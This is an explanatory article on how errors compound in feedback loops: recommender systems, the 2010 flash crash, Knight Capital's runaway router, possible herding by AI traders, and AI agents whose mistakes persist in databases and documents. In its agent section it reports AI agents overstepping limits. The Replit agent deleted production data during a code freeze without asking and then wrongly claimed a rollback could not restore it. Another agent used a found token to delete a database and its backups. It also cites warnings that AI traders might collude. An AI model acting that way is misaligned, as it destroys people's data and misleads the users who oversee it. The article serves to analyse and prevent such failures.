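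Exploration can even strengthen a loop. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the recommender that knew the user's interests exactly, those interests became extreme faster, because the system found items that reinforced themselves more strongly than its existing favourites. More noise slowed this down again. Adding new items did more to keep interests from becoming extreme when the system explored. Random recommendations and the learning algorithm that always tried new items first largely stopped driving interests to extremes, even when the pool of items grew at a decreasing rate. The other learning algorithm needed the pool to grow steadily. The two recommenders that knew the user's interests exactly kept driving them to extremes at every growth rate tested.

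*Reweighting* corrects the data without changing any decisions. The system weights each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of being collected. If police spend 90% of days in district A and 10% in B, a crime they discover in A counts 1.1 times and one in B counts 10 times. Survey statisticians have used this method since the 1950s for samples that some people are more likely to be included in than others. Reweighting corrects the same bias as the filter that Ensign and colleagues proposed, but it keeps every record. If crime rates were equal in the two districts, the filter would discard 82% of the crimes discovered under this patrol split.

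The drawback is that rare observations get a very large weight. Suppose the officer visits B on only 1% of days, so each crime found there counts 100 times. Over 1,000 days, the officer would visit about ten times. With a crime rate of 10%, there is a 35% chance that the officer finds nothing, and the system would estimate that B has no crime. If the officer finds two crimes, the estimate is twice the true rate. Developers often limit the largest weights to reduce this noise, which brings back some of the original bias.

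In a preliminary test on simulated users, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting could, with repeated training, make choices less uniform while giving users more value. They also recommend that platforms record what the recommender was doing when each user made a choice, because that record is needed to work out later how likely the user was to see an item, and so how much weight to give the click.

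Reweighting also can't help with cases that had no chance of appearing in the data. If the officer never goes to B, there are no discovered crimes there to multiply. Exploration gives every case some chance of appearing, and reweighting then lets the system use all its data instead of only the random part. For a film platform, the drawbacks of doing both are probably small enough to make it worthwhile. But for police patrols and loans, the random decisions affect people who have not agreed to take part in an experiment.

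If the bank explores only by lending to more people at the interest rates its model suggests, neither method shows how many defaults those rates caused. Reweighting would give the bank a more representative record of who defaults at those rates. To measure the rates' effect on defaults, it would have to offer some applicants a lower rate at random and compare how often they and the other applicants default. It would lose some interest, but it would learn how strongly its predictions affect its own data, which is the ε in Perdomo and colleagues' condition.

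## How do automated traders turn one bad order into a crash?

Automated trading programs react to the effects of their own orders within seconds, because every trade changes the prices and volumes that they and other programs respond to, whereas a bank may wait years to see how its interest rates affect defaults. In the United States, one such program contributed to a market-wide crash in 2010, and a fault in another cost a trading firm more than $460 million in 2012.

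### The crash of 6 May 2010

The market was already weak that day. By 2:00 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies had fallen 161 points, or about 1.5%, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors were worried about Greece's finances, among other things.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it already owned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, according to which the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time.

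A person selling by hand would probably have slowed down as the price dropped. The program did not, because its rule did not take price into account. Its designers seem to have relied on volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. Heavy trading often means there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth.

High-frequency traders, whose software trades within fractions of a second and rarely builds up large positions, bought many of the first contracts. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they later began buying and reselling contracts among themselves, which the official report calls a "hot potato" effect. CNN Money (2010), citing the same findings, reported that the program sent more sell orders as volume rose.

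| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then begins to recover |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the fall |

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, an average of 2,700 a minute. When the pause began, the buy orders waiting on the exchange covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average rate, the program alone would have used them up in about 23 seconds.

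The exchange had designed the pause to interrupt chains of *stop-loss orders*. These are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so one sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. The price recovered even though the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell.

The selling spread to individual shares through traders who profit from price gaps between markets. They had been buying cheap E-minis while selling funds that track the same index, or the shares in it. Many shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover, partly because the falls triggered small investors' stop-loss orders when there were few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds were at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. At its lowest, the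 Dow was down about 1,000 points, or 9%, on the day.

### How much could the volume rule speed up the selling?

The first section's rule for loops gives a rough answer. Suppose each contract the program sold changed hands five times within a minute, counting the program's own sale. Selling one more contract would then add five to that minute's volume. The program would sell 9% of those five in the next minute, a gain of 0.45. Its selling rate would settle at about 1.7 times what it would have been if nobody resold the contracts.

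If each contract changed hands ten times, the gain would be 0.9, and the program would sell about nine times as fast. For the gain to exceed 1, each contract would have to change hands more than 11 times a minute. At that point, the program's sales and the resales that followed would make up all the trading in the market, so investors selling because of the news from Europe would have made no trades.

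The volume rule therefore probably sped up the selling but didn't make it grow without limit. The price could still collapse because buyers were disappearing at the same time. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who normally act as intermediaries between buyers and sellers never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts. That is 8% of what the program had to sell, so they had to pass most of it on.

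### The dispute over the cause

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official account did not convince everyone in the industry. Its headline suggested that the hot potato "may be a red herring". The best evidence on high-frequency traders comes from Kirilenko and colleagues, who had records of every E-mini trade, with account identifiers, for 6 May and the three days before it. On ordinary days, these traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price rose and sell in the seconds when it fell. They kept to this pattern during the crash, while the slower intermediaries changed theirs.

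This counts against the idea that high-frequency traders panicked, but they may still have done harm. A trading rule that is harmless on an ordinary day can make a fall worse when there are few buyers. Regulators based part of their account on an early version of this study, so their account and the study are not independent evidence.

Critics also disagree about how the seller traded. The market-data firm Nanex argues that the program never placed orders that could execute immediately, but waited for buyers to accept its price. A seller who waits pushes the price down less directly. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the program's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute at the best price available. They also argue that the usual link between the E-mini and the largest fund tracking the same index may have broken down. If so, buyers in one market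 could no longer support the price in the other.

In another study that Kirilenko and colleagues cite, Ananth Madhavan found that the funds that traded at absurd prices tended to be those whose trading was split across many exchanges. This helps explain why individual funds did so much worse than the E-mini, which trades on a single exchange.

The evidence supports much of the loop account. The program kept selling as the price fell, buyers nearly ran out, and falling prices triggered further sales of shares. The hot potato claim has the weakest support. Fast traders did pass contracts around, but it is uncertain how much extra selling this caused. The evidence also doesn't show that the program caused the crash by itself, since the market was thin and traders were nervous before the program started.

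### How Knight Capital kept filling the same orders

Knight Capital was a large American broker whose software handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, Knight bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. The details come from the SEC's 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

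The fault was in a router, a program that splits each customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. Old code on the router, called Power Peg, had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg.

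In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician did not install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router did not receive that information.

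In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back later. In 37 of the 154 stocks involved, Knight made up more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%.

Staff had a chance to find the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight employees 97 e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set up these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

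Senior employees noticed unusual positions soon after the market opened at 9:30. But the account also held positions from other sources, so the employees could not quickly tell where the unusual ones came from. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

One of their attempts to fix the problem made it worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. If customer orders were spread evenly across the servers, errors could then have occurred up to eight times as fast.

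In the first section's terms, the gain was close to 1, because the unwanted positions piled up but did not make the router send more orders. The harm came from *d*, the new error added at each step, which the engineers increased. Knight's losses therefore grew very fast without the kind of compounding in which one error causes the next, except that the engineers made their mistake in response to the first one.

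### Why no automatic limit stopped the trading

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. Growing at their average rate, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

The firm's main monitoring tool could not block orders, sent no automatic warnings and did not display the limits, so a person watching it had to remember them. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate.

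A separate control limited some orders to prices within 9.5% of the market price. It did not cover the 212 orders, which customers had placed before the market opened, and it would not have stopped repeated orders at normal prices. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it could have had one for the router too.

An earlier accident had given Knight a reason to look for such gaps. In October 2011 one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send wrong orders.

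### A misleading signal and a missing one

The mutual fund company's program in 2010 worked as its designers intended, so a search for bugs would have found nothing wrong. But it reacted to trading volume, which its own selling could raise. Knight's router had lost the signal that should have stopped it. A test order for 100 shares would probably have revealed the fault, because the router would have kept going past 100.

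The two failures also needed different safeguards. In 2010, a rule that slowed the selling as the price fell would have weakened the loop, but a cap on total contracts would have done nothing, because the program had sold less than half of its 75,000 when the market paused. At Knight, a separate count of completed trades could have stopped the router almost at once. A price limit would have caught only part of the problem, because many of the stocks the router traded did not move far.

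### Do pauses calm a falling market?

In 2010, American exchanges could halt the whole market only after the Dow had fallen by at least 10%, so the crash did not trigger a halt. Soon afterwards, the SEC and the exchanges introduced trading pauses for individual shares whose prices moved too far.

Since 2013, a system of price bands has largely replaced them. Most large companies' shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. The bands are wider for other shares and at certain times of day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The bands would have blocked the trades at prices 60% or more away from the earlier price.

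The whole market now pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day. The 7% and 13% thresholds do not apply late in the afternoon.

A trading pause gives buyers time to find out whether a price is a bargain or reflects bad news. It also breaks any loop in which programs react to each other's trades. But traders who expect a pause may rush to sell before it begins, which makes the price fall faster as it nears the threshold that triggers the pause.

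The 2010 crash is weak evidence that pausing trading helps. The E-mini steadied right after its five-second stop, while many shares without such a stop kept falling. But trading in those shares was also spread over more exchanges, and the E-mini might have recovered anyway.

China's experience in January 2016 suggests the opposite. Its new system paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On two days in the same week, the market reached the 7% limit within minutes of reopening after the pause, and regulators then suspended the system. Because the two thresholds were so close, investors had good reason to sell quickly before the market closed.

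In March 2020, early in the pandemic, American shares hit the 7% threshold on four days. The market never fell as far as 13%, but on three of those days it closed below the level at which it had paused. Investors were reacting to real bad news, which a pause can't change. None of these cases shows what would have happened without the pause, so the average effect remains unclear. Pauses seem most useful when buyers are only briefly missing, as in 2010, and when the next threshold is far away.

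### Would AI traders all sell at once?

Language models could create a different kind of danger if many firms use the same few models to trade. Suppose 100 traders each have a 10% chance of selling on a piece of news. If they decide independently, the chance that at least 30 of them sell is about 1 in 40 million. If they use one model that gives them all the same answer, there is a 10% chance that all 100 sell. On average, ten traders sell in either case, so testing one trader at a time would not reveal the difference.

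Such *herding* becomes a loop if the traders also react to the fall they have caused. Imagine that bad news lowers prices by 1%, and that AI traders respond to any fall by selling enough to lower prices by a further 45% of that fall. Prices fall by 1.8% in total. If twice as much money follows the same strategy, the gain doubles from 0.45 to 0.9 and the total fall is 10%. A market could therefore seem stable for a long time as AI trading grows, and then become fragile quite quickly.

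The Bank of England has warned about this several times in 2026. In April, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden described work on when AI traders might herd and make a crisis worse, in a letter to Parliament titled *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). In June, she said in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents reacting alike to the same prompts or triggers could make prices swing more, especially if their goals drift from what their owners intended.

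In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that AI traders might collude and might threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control agents, both individually and in groups.

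These are warnings, not reports of a crash that AI traders have caused. In July, the Bank of England said trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk work, rather than letting it trade by itself. A wider survey of British financial firms, published in October, found that 80% of firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions under human control. About 46% let agents act within set limits, and only 2% gave them broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The survey covered all kinds of financial work, so it does not show how many agents trade.

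Human control may not prevent herding either. If 100 fund managers get the same advice from the same model, each can check it carefully, find it sensible and sell, with no way to see that the other 99 are about to do the same.

### What simulations can show so far

In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built a simulated stock market in which language models traded with each other. The models had different strategies, information and starting wealth. They placed orders on a realistic exchange, where an order might be only partly filled, and explained their decisions. They consistently followed their assigned strategies.

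That makes the models easier to predict, but it could also be dangerous in a crash. A model told to sell when prices fall may keep selling however far they fall, much as the 2010 program did. Consistency makes herding worse if most firms choose similar strategies, but if they choose different ones, traders may balance each other out, with some buying what others sell. When a researcher assigns the strategies in a simulation, the results can't show how similar real firms' choices would be. Language models already guide some real trading, but the amounts are small. Slides by Lopez-Lira mention strategies based on these models that manage 50 million, compared with the $4.1 billion order of 2010.

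As of June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, was still running a larger project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) puts language models in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. BIS plans to compare them with traders that follow simple fixed rules, look for what makes the models behave alike, and test whether they amplify a crisis. The comparison with fixed-rule traders matters because ordinary programs and people herd too. If language models herd no more than the traders they replace, they may not make markets more dangerous.

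The simulations could also test ways to stop a crash. Breeden suggested circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or halt trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The Bank has not settled on a design. In the 2010 crash, high-frequency traders were among the first to buy what the program sold, so switching off every AI trader at once could remove buyers just when sellers need them.

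The other difficulty is that a five-second pause is long for a high-frequency trader but too short for a slow language-model agent. The agents in the database experiment from the first section took about half a minute per query, so at that speed the pause would end before an agent had finished reading the news.

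## What happens when an agent's mistakes stay in files, databases and other agents' work?

Knight Capital still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router had stopped trading. An AI agent's mistakes can also remain after it stops running, as an altered file, a deleted record, a message to a customer or a note in its long-term memory. Whoever reads the file next, whether a person, another agent or the same agent a week later, will usually treat it as correct.

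Starting a new session clears errors from the transcript but not from files, and it can make the errors in files harder to catch. Suppose an agent guesses that a server called db-2 is a test machine and saves "db-2: test server" in its notes. The transcript showed that this was a guess, but the note doesn't, so a later session could wipe db-2 while correctly following its notes, even if the guess was wrong.

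### Which mistakes can people undo?

| Mistake | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Overwriting a file when the software keeps old versions | Yes |
| Deleting a database that the host keeps for another 48 hours | Only if someone notices within two days |
| E-mailing a customer's private data to a stranger | No |

The same deletion can be reversible or permanent depending on how the agent carries it out. Until the spring of 2026, customers of the hosting company Railway who deleted stored data on its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion. When a program sent the same instruction through Railway's API, the deletion was immediate and permanent, as an employee told a customer in *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway support thread about a deletion that April.

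An agent deleted the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The company's founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, also deleted the backups stored with the database. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found a token on the user's machine that gave it access to the whole account.

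Railway had separate disaster backups and restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway (2026) announced that it now also delays deletions by software for 48 hours, which only helps customers who notice in time. A company with a 50% chance each day of noticing that its data are missing would miss the deadline a quarter of the time.

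Other losses seem to have been at least partly permanent. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"; Antipov, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only some of the data. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) describes the loss of months of editing.

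Restoring the data doesn't undo everything that followed from the mistake. If an agent sets a price too low and customers order at that price, the company still has those orders after it corrects the price.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. He had also told it to always show him proposed changes before making them, according to SFist (2025). The agent's first known error was to run commands, without asking, that deleted the real data in the production database.

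The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier version, couldn't recover the data. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the rollback did work, though Fortune (2025) reports instead that he recovered the data manually. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own guide said a rollback included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that he could recover.

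Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and promised to separate development databases from production ones, so part of the problem was that an agent working on a development version could reach the real data. It is less clear why the agent ran the commands. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's statement that it "panicked", but this is weak evidence, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any mistake.

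### How one old file led to the wrong deletion

A better documented accident happened on 26 February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who publishes as alexeyondata, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, with the coding agent Claude Code and Terraform, a program that creates and deletes servers and databases. Terraform records what it manages in a *state file*, which Grigorev had left on his old computer.

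1. Without the state file, Terraform treated the account as empty and began to create servers that already existed. Grigorev noticed the long list and stopped it partway.
2. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. It started to do so with AWS's own commands.
3. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and told the agent to use it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed a course platform that Grigorev also ran. He didn't notice.
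4. The agent reported that it couldn't finish with AWS's commands and would use Terraform's "destroy" command instead, since Terraform had created the duplicates. Grigorev found this logical and let it continue.
5. The command destroyed the course platform, including the database with two and a half years of students' work and its automatic backups.

Fortune (2026) traces the accident to a setup mistake on the new laptop. Until step 3, that first error had only produced some unwanted duplicates. Replacing the state file changed what the later command would delete, but nothing in the command showed this. Grigorev could have stopped the command, but he would have had to check the state file to see why he should.

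He had also increased the possible damage by ignoring Claude's advice to keep the new website separate from the course platform. He put them in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. AWS staff found a copy of the database that he couldn't see in his own account, and 24 hours after the deletion they restored the database, which had 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

These accidents became public because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often agents destroy data.

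### How much damage builds up in a document?

People soon notice a missing database, but a wrong number in a document can go unnoticed for months. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how such errors build up by giving 19 models real documents to edit from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and sheet music. Each editing task came with a second task that reversed it, so a perfect model would reproduce the original. For example, a model had to split a non-profit's ledger into one file per type of expense, then merge the files back in date order.

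The main test had ten such round trips, or 20 edits. After each round trip, a program compared the document's content with the original, ignoring harmless changes such as writing 0.2 kg for 200 g. Every edit took place in a new session, so the model didn't see its earlier answers, and errors could carry over only through the document. Self-conditioning on the transcript therefore can't explain the results.

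| Edits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 45.6 |
| 4 | 93.5 | 90.1 | 89.3 | 29.6 |
| 10 | 86.6 | 79.5 | 79.4 | 18.8 |
| 20 | 80.9 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 14.7 |

On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip, 5.0 in the second, 2.6 in the fifth and 0.6 in the tenth. Its score kept falling in a longer test, from 72.9 after 20 edits to 66.2 after 50 and 58.7 after 100, so the damage did not level off as the shrinking losses had suggested. Fitting the first section's rule to the first 20 edits gives a gain of 0.82 and predicts that the total loss will settle at about 34 points, but it had passed 41 by the end of the longer test.

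The gain can be below 1 even if the models weren't repairing the documents. A passage can only be lost once, and because the tasks repeated, content that had survived a task once would probably survive it again.

The errors that Laban and colleagues describe as compounding certainly lasted and added up. But the damage slowed as the documents got worse, so there is little sign that one error caused the next. The effect of document length also fits this. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 after 20, so ten times as many edits made the loss only five times as large.

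A few large failures, round trips that lost at least 10 points each, caused about 80% of the total loss. With GPT-5.4, 14% of runs had such a failure in the first round trip and 55% had one by the tenth. If the chance had stayed at 14% in every round trip, 78% of runs would have had one by the tenth, so some documents were probably much safer than others. A user who checks the first few edits and finds no mistakes may still lose a large part of the document later.

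Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly changed it. Changes can be harder to spot, as when a recipe still lists every ingredient but calls for 800 grams of butter instead of 200.

Giving the models tools to edit files and run code didn't help, though the harness was basic. GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3 with tools, compared with 71.5 without them. But 17 of the 19 models handled Python code without loss, so the average is a poor guide to programming. Laban and colleagues found that splitting and merging documents was harder than making local changes, so ordinary edits may do less damage. Newer models probably do better, given how much GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-4o.

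### How errors spread through a team of agents

When several agents share a task, each may build on files and messages from the others. According to *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), if *n* agents work separately on parts of a task without checks, the team fails at most *n* times as often as one agent fails on its own part. If four agents each have an independent 5% chance of an error, at least one makes an error 18.5% of the time. If a coordinator catches 80% of the errors, the team fails 3.9% of the time.

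When agents read each other's work, an error can also spread like an infection. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) derives a condition for this that is almost the first section's gain:

gain = 1 − correction rate + (spread rate × connectivity)

If every agent reads the work of the same number of other agents, connectivity is that number. Suppose that in each round an agent has a 30% chance of correcting an error it has picked up, and a 10% chance of picking up that error from each agent it reads that has it. The gain is 0.9 if every agent reads two others, so the error tends to die out, but 1.1 if every agent reads four, so the error spreads.

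A coordinator can increase or reduce the spread of errors. In the experiments in *From Spark to Fire*, errors quickly reached the whole team when messages went through a central agent. But in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 study by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, coordinators compared the other agents' work before combining it, and errors spread less. The study tested nine models on six kinds of task and gave single agents and teams similar computing budgets.

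| Structure | Estimated error amplification | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, nobody compares their answers | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Agents debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Coordinator checks the others' work | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator, and agents also message each other | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification figure of 17.2 from the text that the agents produced, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that the separate agents failed 17 times as often. They failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times as often as the single agent, which failed on 53%. After the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams, the amplification figure by itself no longer predicted success.

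Teams of agents that checked their members' work by comparing it made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while teams that didn't made 4.6% more. Whether a team did better overall than a single agent depended on the task. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39–70% worse.

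### Why agents in a team let problems pass

An agent may notice a problem and leave it alone because it is part of someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a single Claude agent and with a team of agents made up of a manager and eight programmers. The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two requirements.

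The teams chose to save money far more often. With Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 or less for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So testing a model alone, or in a team on a different task, would not have predicted how its teams behaved.

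Srinivasan and colleagues blame *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The sepsis teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The evidence is weaker for the recommender, where these differences consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The Claude model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have affected its labels.

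The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and make one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. Reviews by the manager, a colleague or a dedicated reviewer didn't reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

Agents that work for different people don't share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a single agent that served everyone, in four settings with shared resources. The single agent generally did better. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. In larger teams, many agents never acted.

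A different problem appeared when agents placed a group order or booking in which one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent placing the order, but it reached that agent's context before the order was placed in only 47–67% of cases. When it did, the order respected the request 56–68% of the time, compared with 19–36% when it didn't.

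Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with Opus 5. Simply trying again worked 46% of the time, and letting only one lead agent place the order worked 47% of the time. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. Adding a lead agent did help with the computing budget. Putting one agent in charge seems to help when nobody is setting priorities, but not when the agent making the decision hasn't seen the facts.

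Agents can also pass on unsupported claims. The researchers used Opus 5 to judge the transcripts, and it flagged an unsupported claim about a person in 58% of the Opus 5 teams' runs in the ordering tests. Other agents may treat such a claim as fact, though the study doesn't show that these claims made the results worse.

### When is a second agent a real check?

If two agents each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20% still get through. Copies of one model are likely to miss some of the same errors, just as traders using the same model may all sell at once.

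What the second agent looks at also matters. In Grigorev's case, a second agent that read only the first one's explanation would probably have approved the "destroy" command, as he did. One that listed everything the command would delete could have noticed the course platform.

PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) describes a check of this second kind. One agent proposes a change to a database and tries it on a copy. A second agent reviews the proposal and measurements from the trial, and can reject the change before it reaches the real database. In the company's tests, models working alone made 13 harmful changes. The second agent blocked 12 of them and approved 99.7% of the safe changes. PostgresAI sells database tools and designed the test itself. With only 13 harmful changes, the true catch rate could be as low as about 64%.

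## What can stop an error from growing?

The second agent in PostgresAI's tests blocked harmful changes before they reached the database. This lowers *d*, the new error that each step adds in the first section's rule for loops. Other remedies detect errors earlier, lower the gain, or limit the damage an error can do. Most systems need several of these remedies, because even a very accurate agent eventually makes a mistake, and a spending limit doesn't make an agent more accurate.

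### Fewer new errors: voting on every step

If a model's mistakes are random slips, asking it the same question several times and comparing the answers removes most of them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, and got every move right.

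For each move, the system sampled answers until one led every other by *k* votes. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and each vote is independently right with probability *p*. The chance of accepting the right answer is then:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The formula follows from a symmetry. If a sequence of votes ends with the right answer *k* ahead, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead. The new sequence has *k* more wrong votes and *k* fewer right ones, so its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times that of the original.

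If *p* is 0.99, each vote added to the lead makes errors about 99 times rarer. A lead of three leaves about one error per million steps, and a lead of four about one per hundred million. The chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error is about 34% with a lead of three and 99% with four.

Each step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) answers. The table gives the lead and the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle.

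| Chance that one answer is right | Lead needed | Answers per step |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Longer tasks need few extra votes per step, because the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If each vote is right 99% of the time, raising the required lead by one vote is enough for a task 99 times as long. If each vote is right 50% of the time or less, no lead is enough when all the wrong votes go to one answer.

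The model made roughly one error per thousand answers, so a lead of three votes was enough. Nearly all moves needed three to five votes, but one took 18. In the published samples from that move, the wrong answers came from confusing the bottom disk on a peg with the top one. These answers gave the same wrong move but different resulting positions, so the wrong votes were split between separate candidates.

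The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 10% of the very long answers were wrong. Discarding suspect answers mainly reduced the number of moves where the first two votes were both wrong, the most dangerous case for voting. Small models gave the most reliability per dollar, according to Cognizant (2025), the company whose lab led the work.

Voting needs small steps because answers have to match exactly. If the model wrote 1,000 moves at a time with 99% accuracy per move, only about one answer in 23,000 would be fully correct, and the cost would rise more than 10,000-fold. Someone also has to divide the task into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the winning strategy in the prompt. No such strategy exists for deciding which customer accounts are dormant. If most answers overlook the customers who order by phone, voting will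 select a wrong answer.

### When the majority is wrong

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested voting on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The model o4-mini almost never erred on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If 40% of answers are right, accepting an answer once it leads by three votes gives the right one 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2% of the time.

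| Pieces per block | Moves | Solved with one answer per move | Solved with voting | Solved with looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in 96% of runs when each block had 16 pieces but never when each block had 15, so the puzzle's length doesn't explain the failures.

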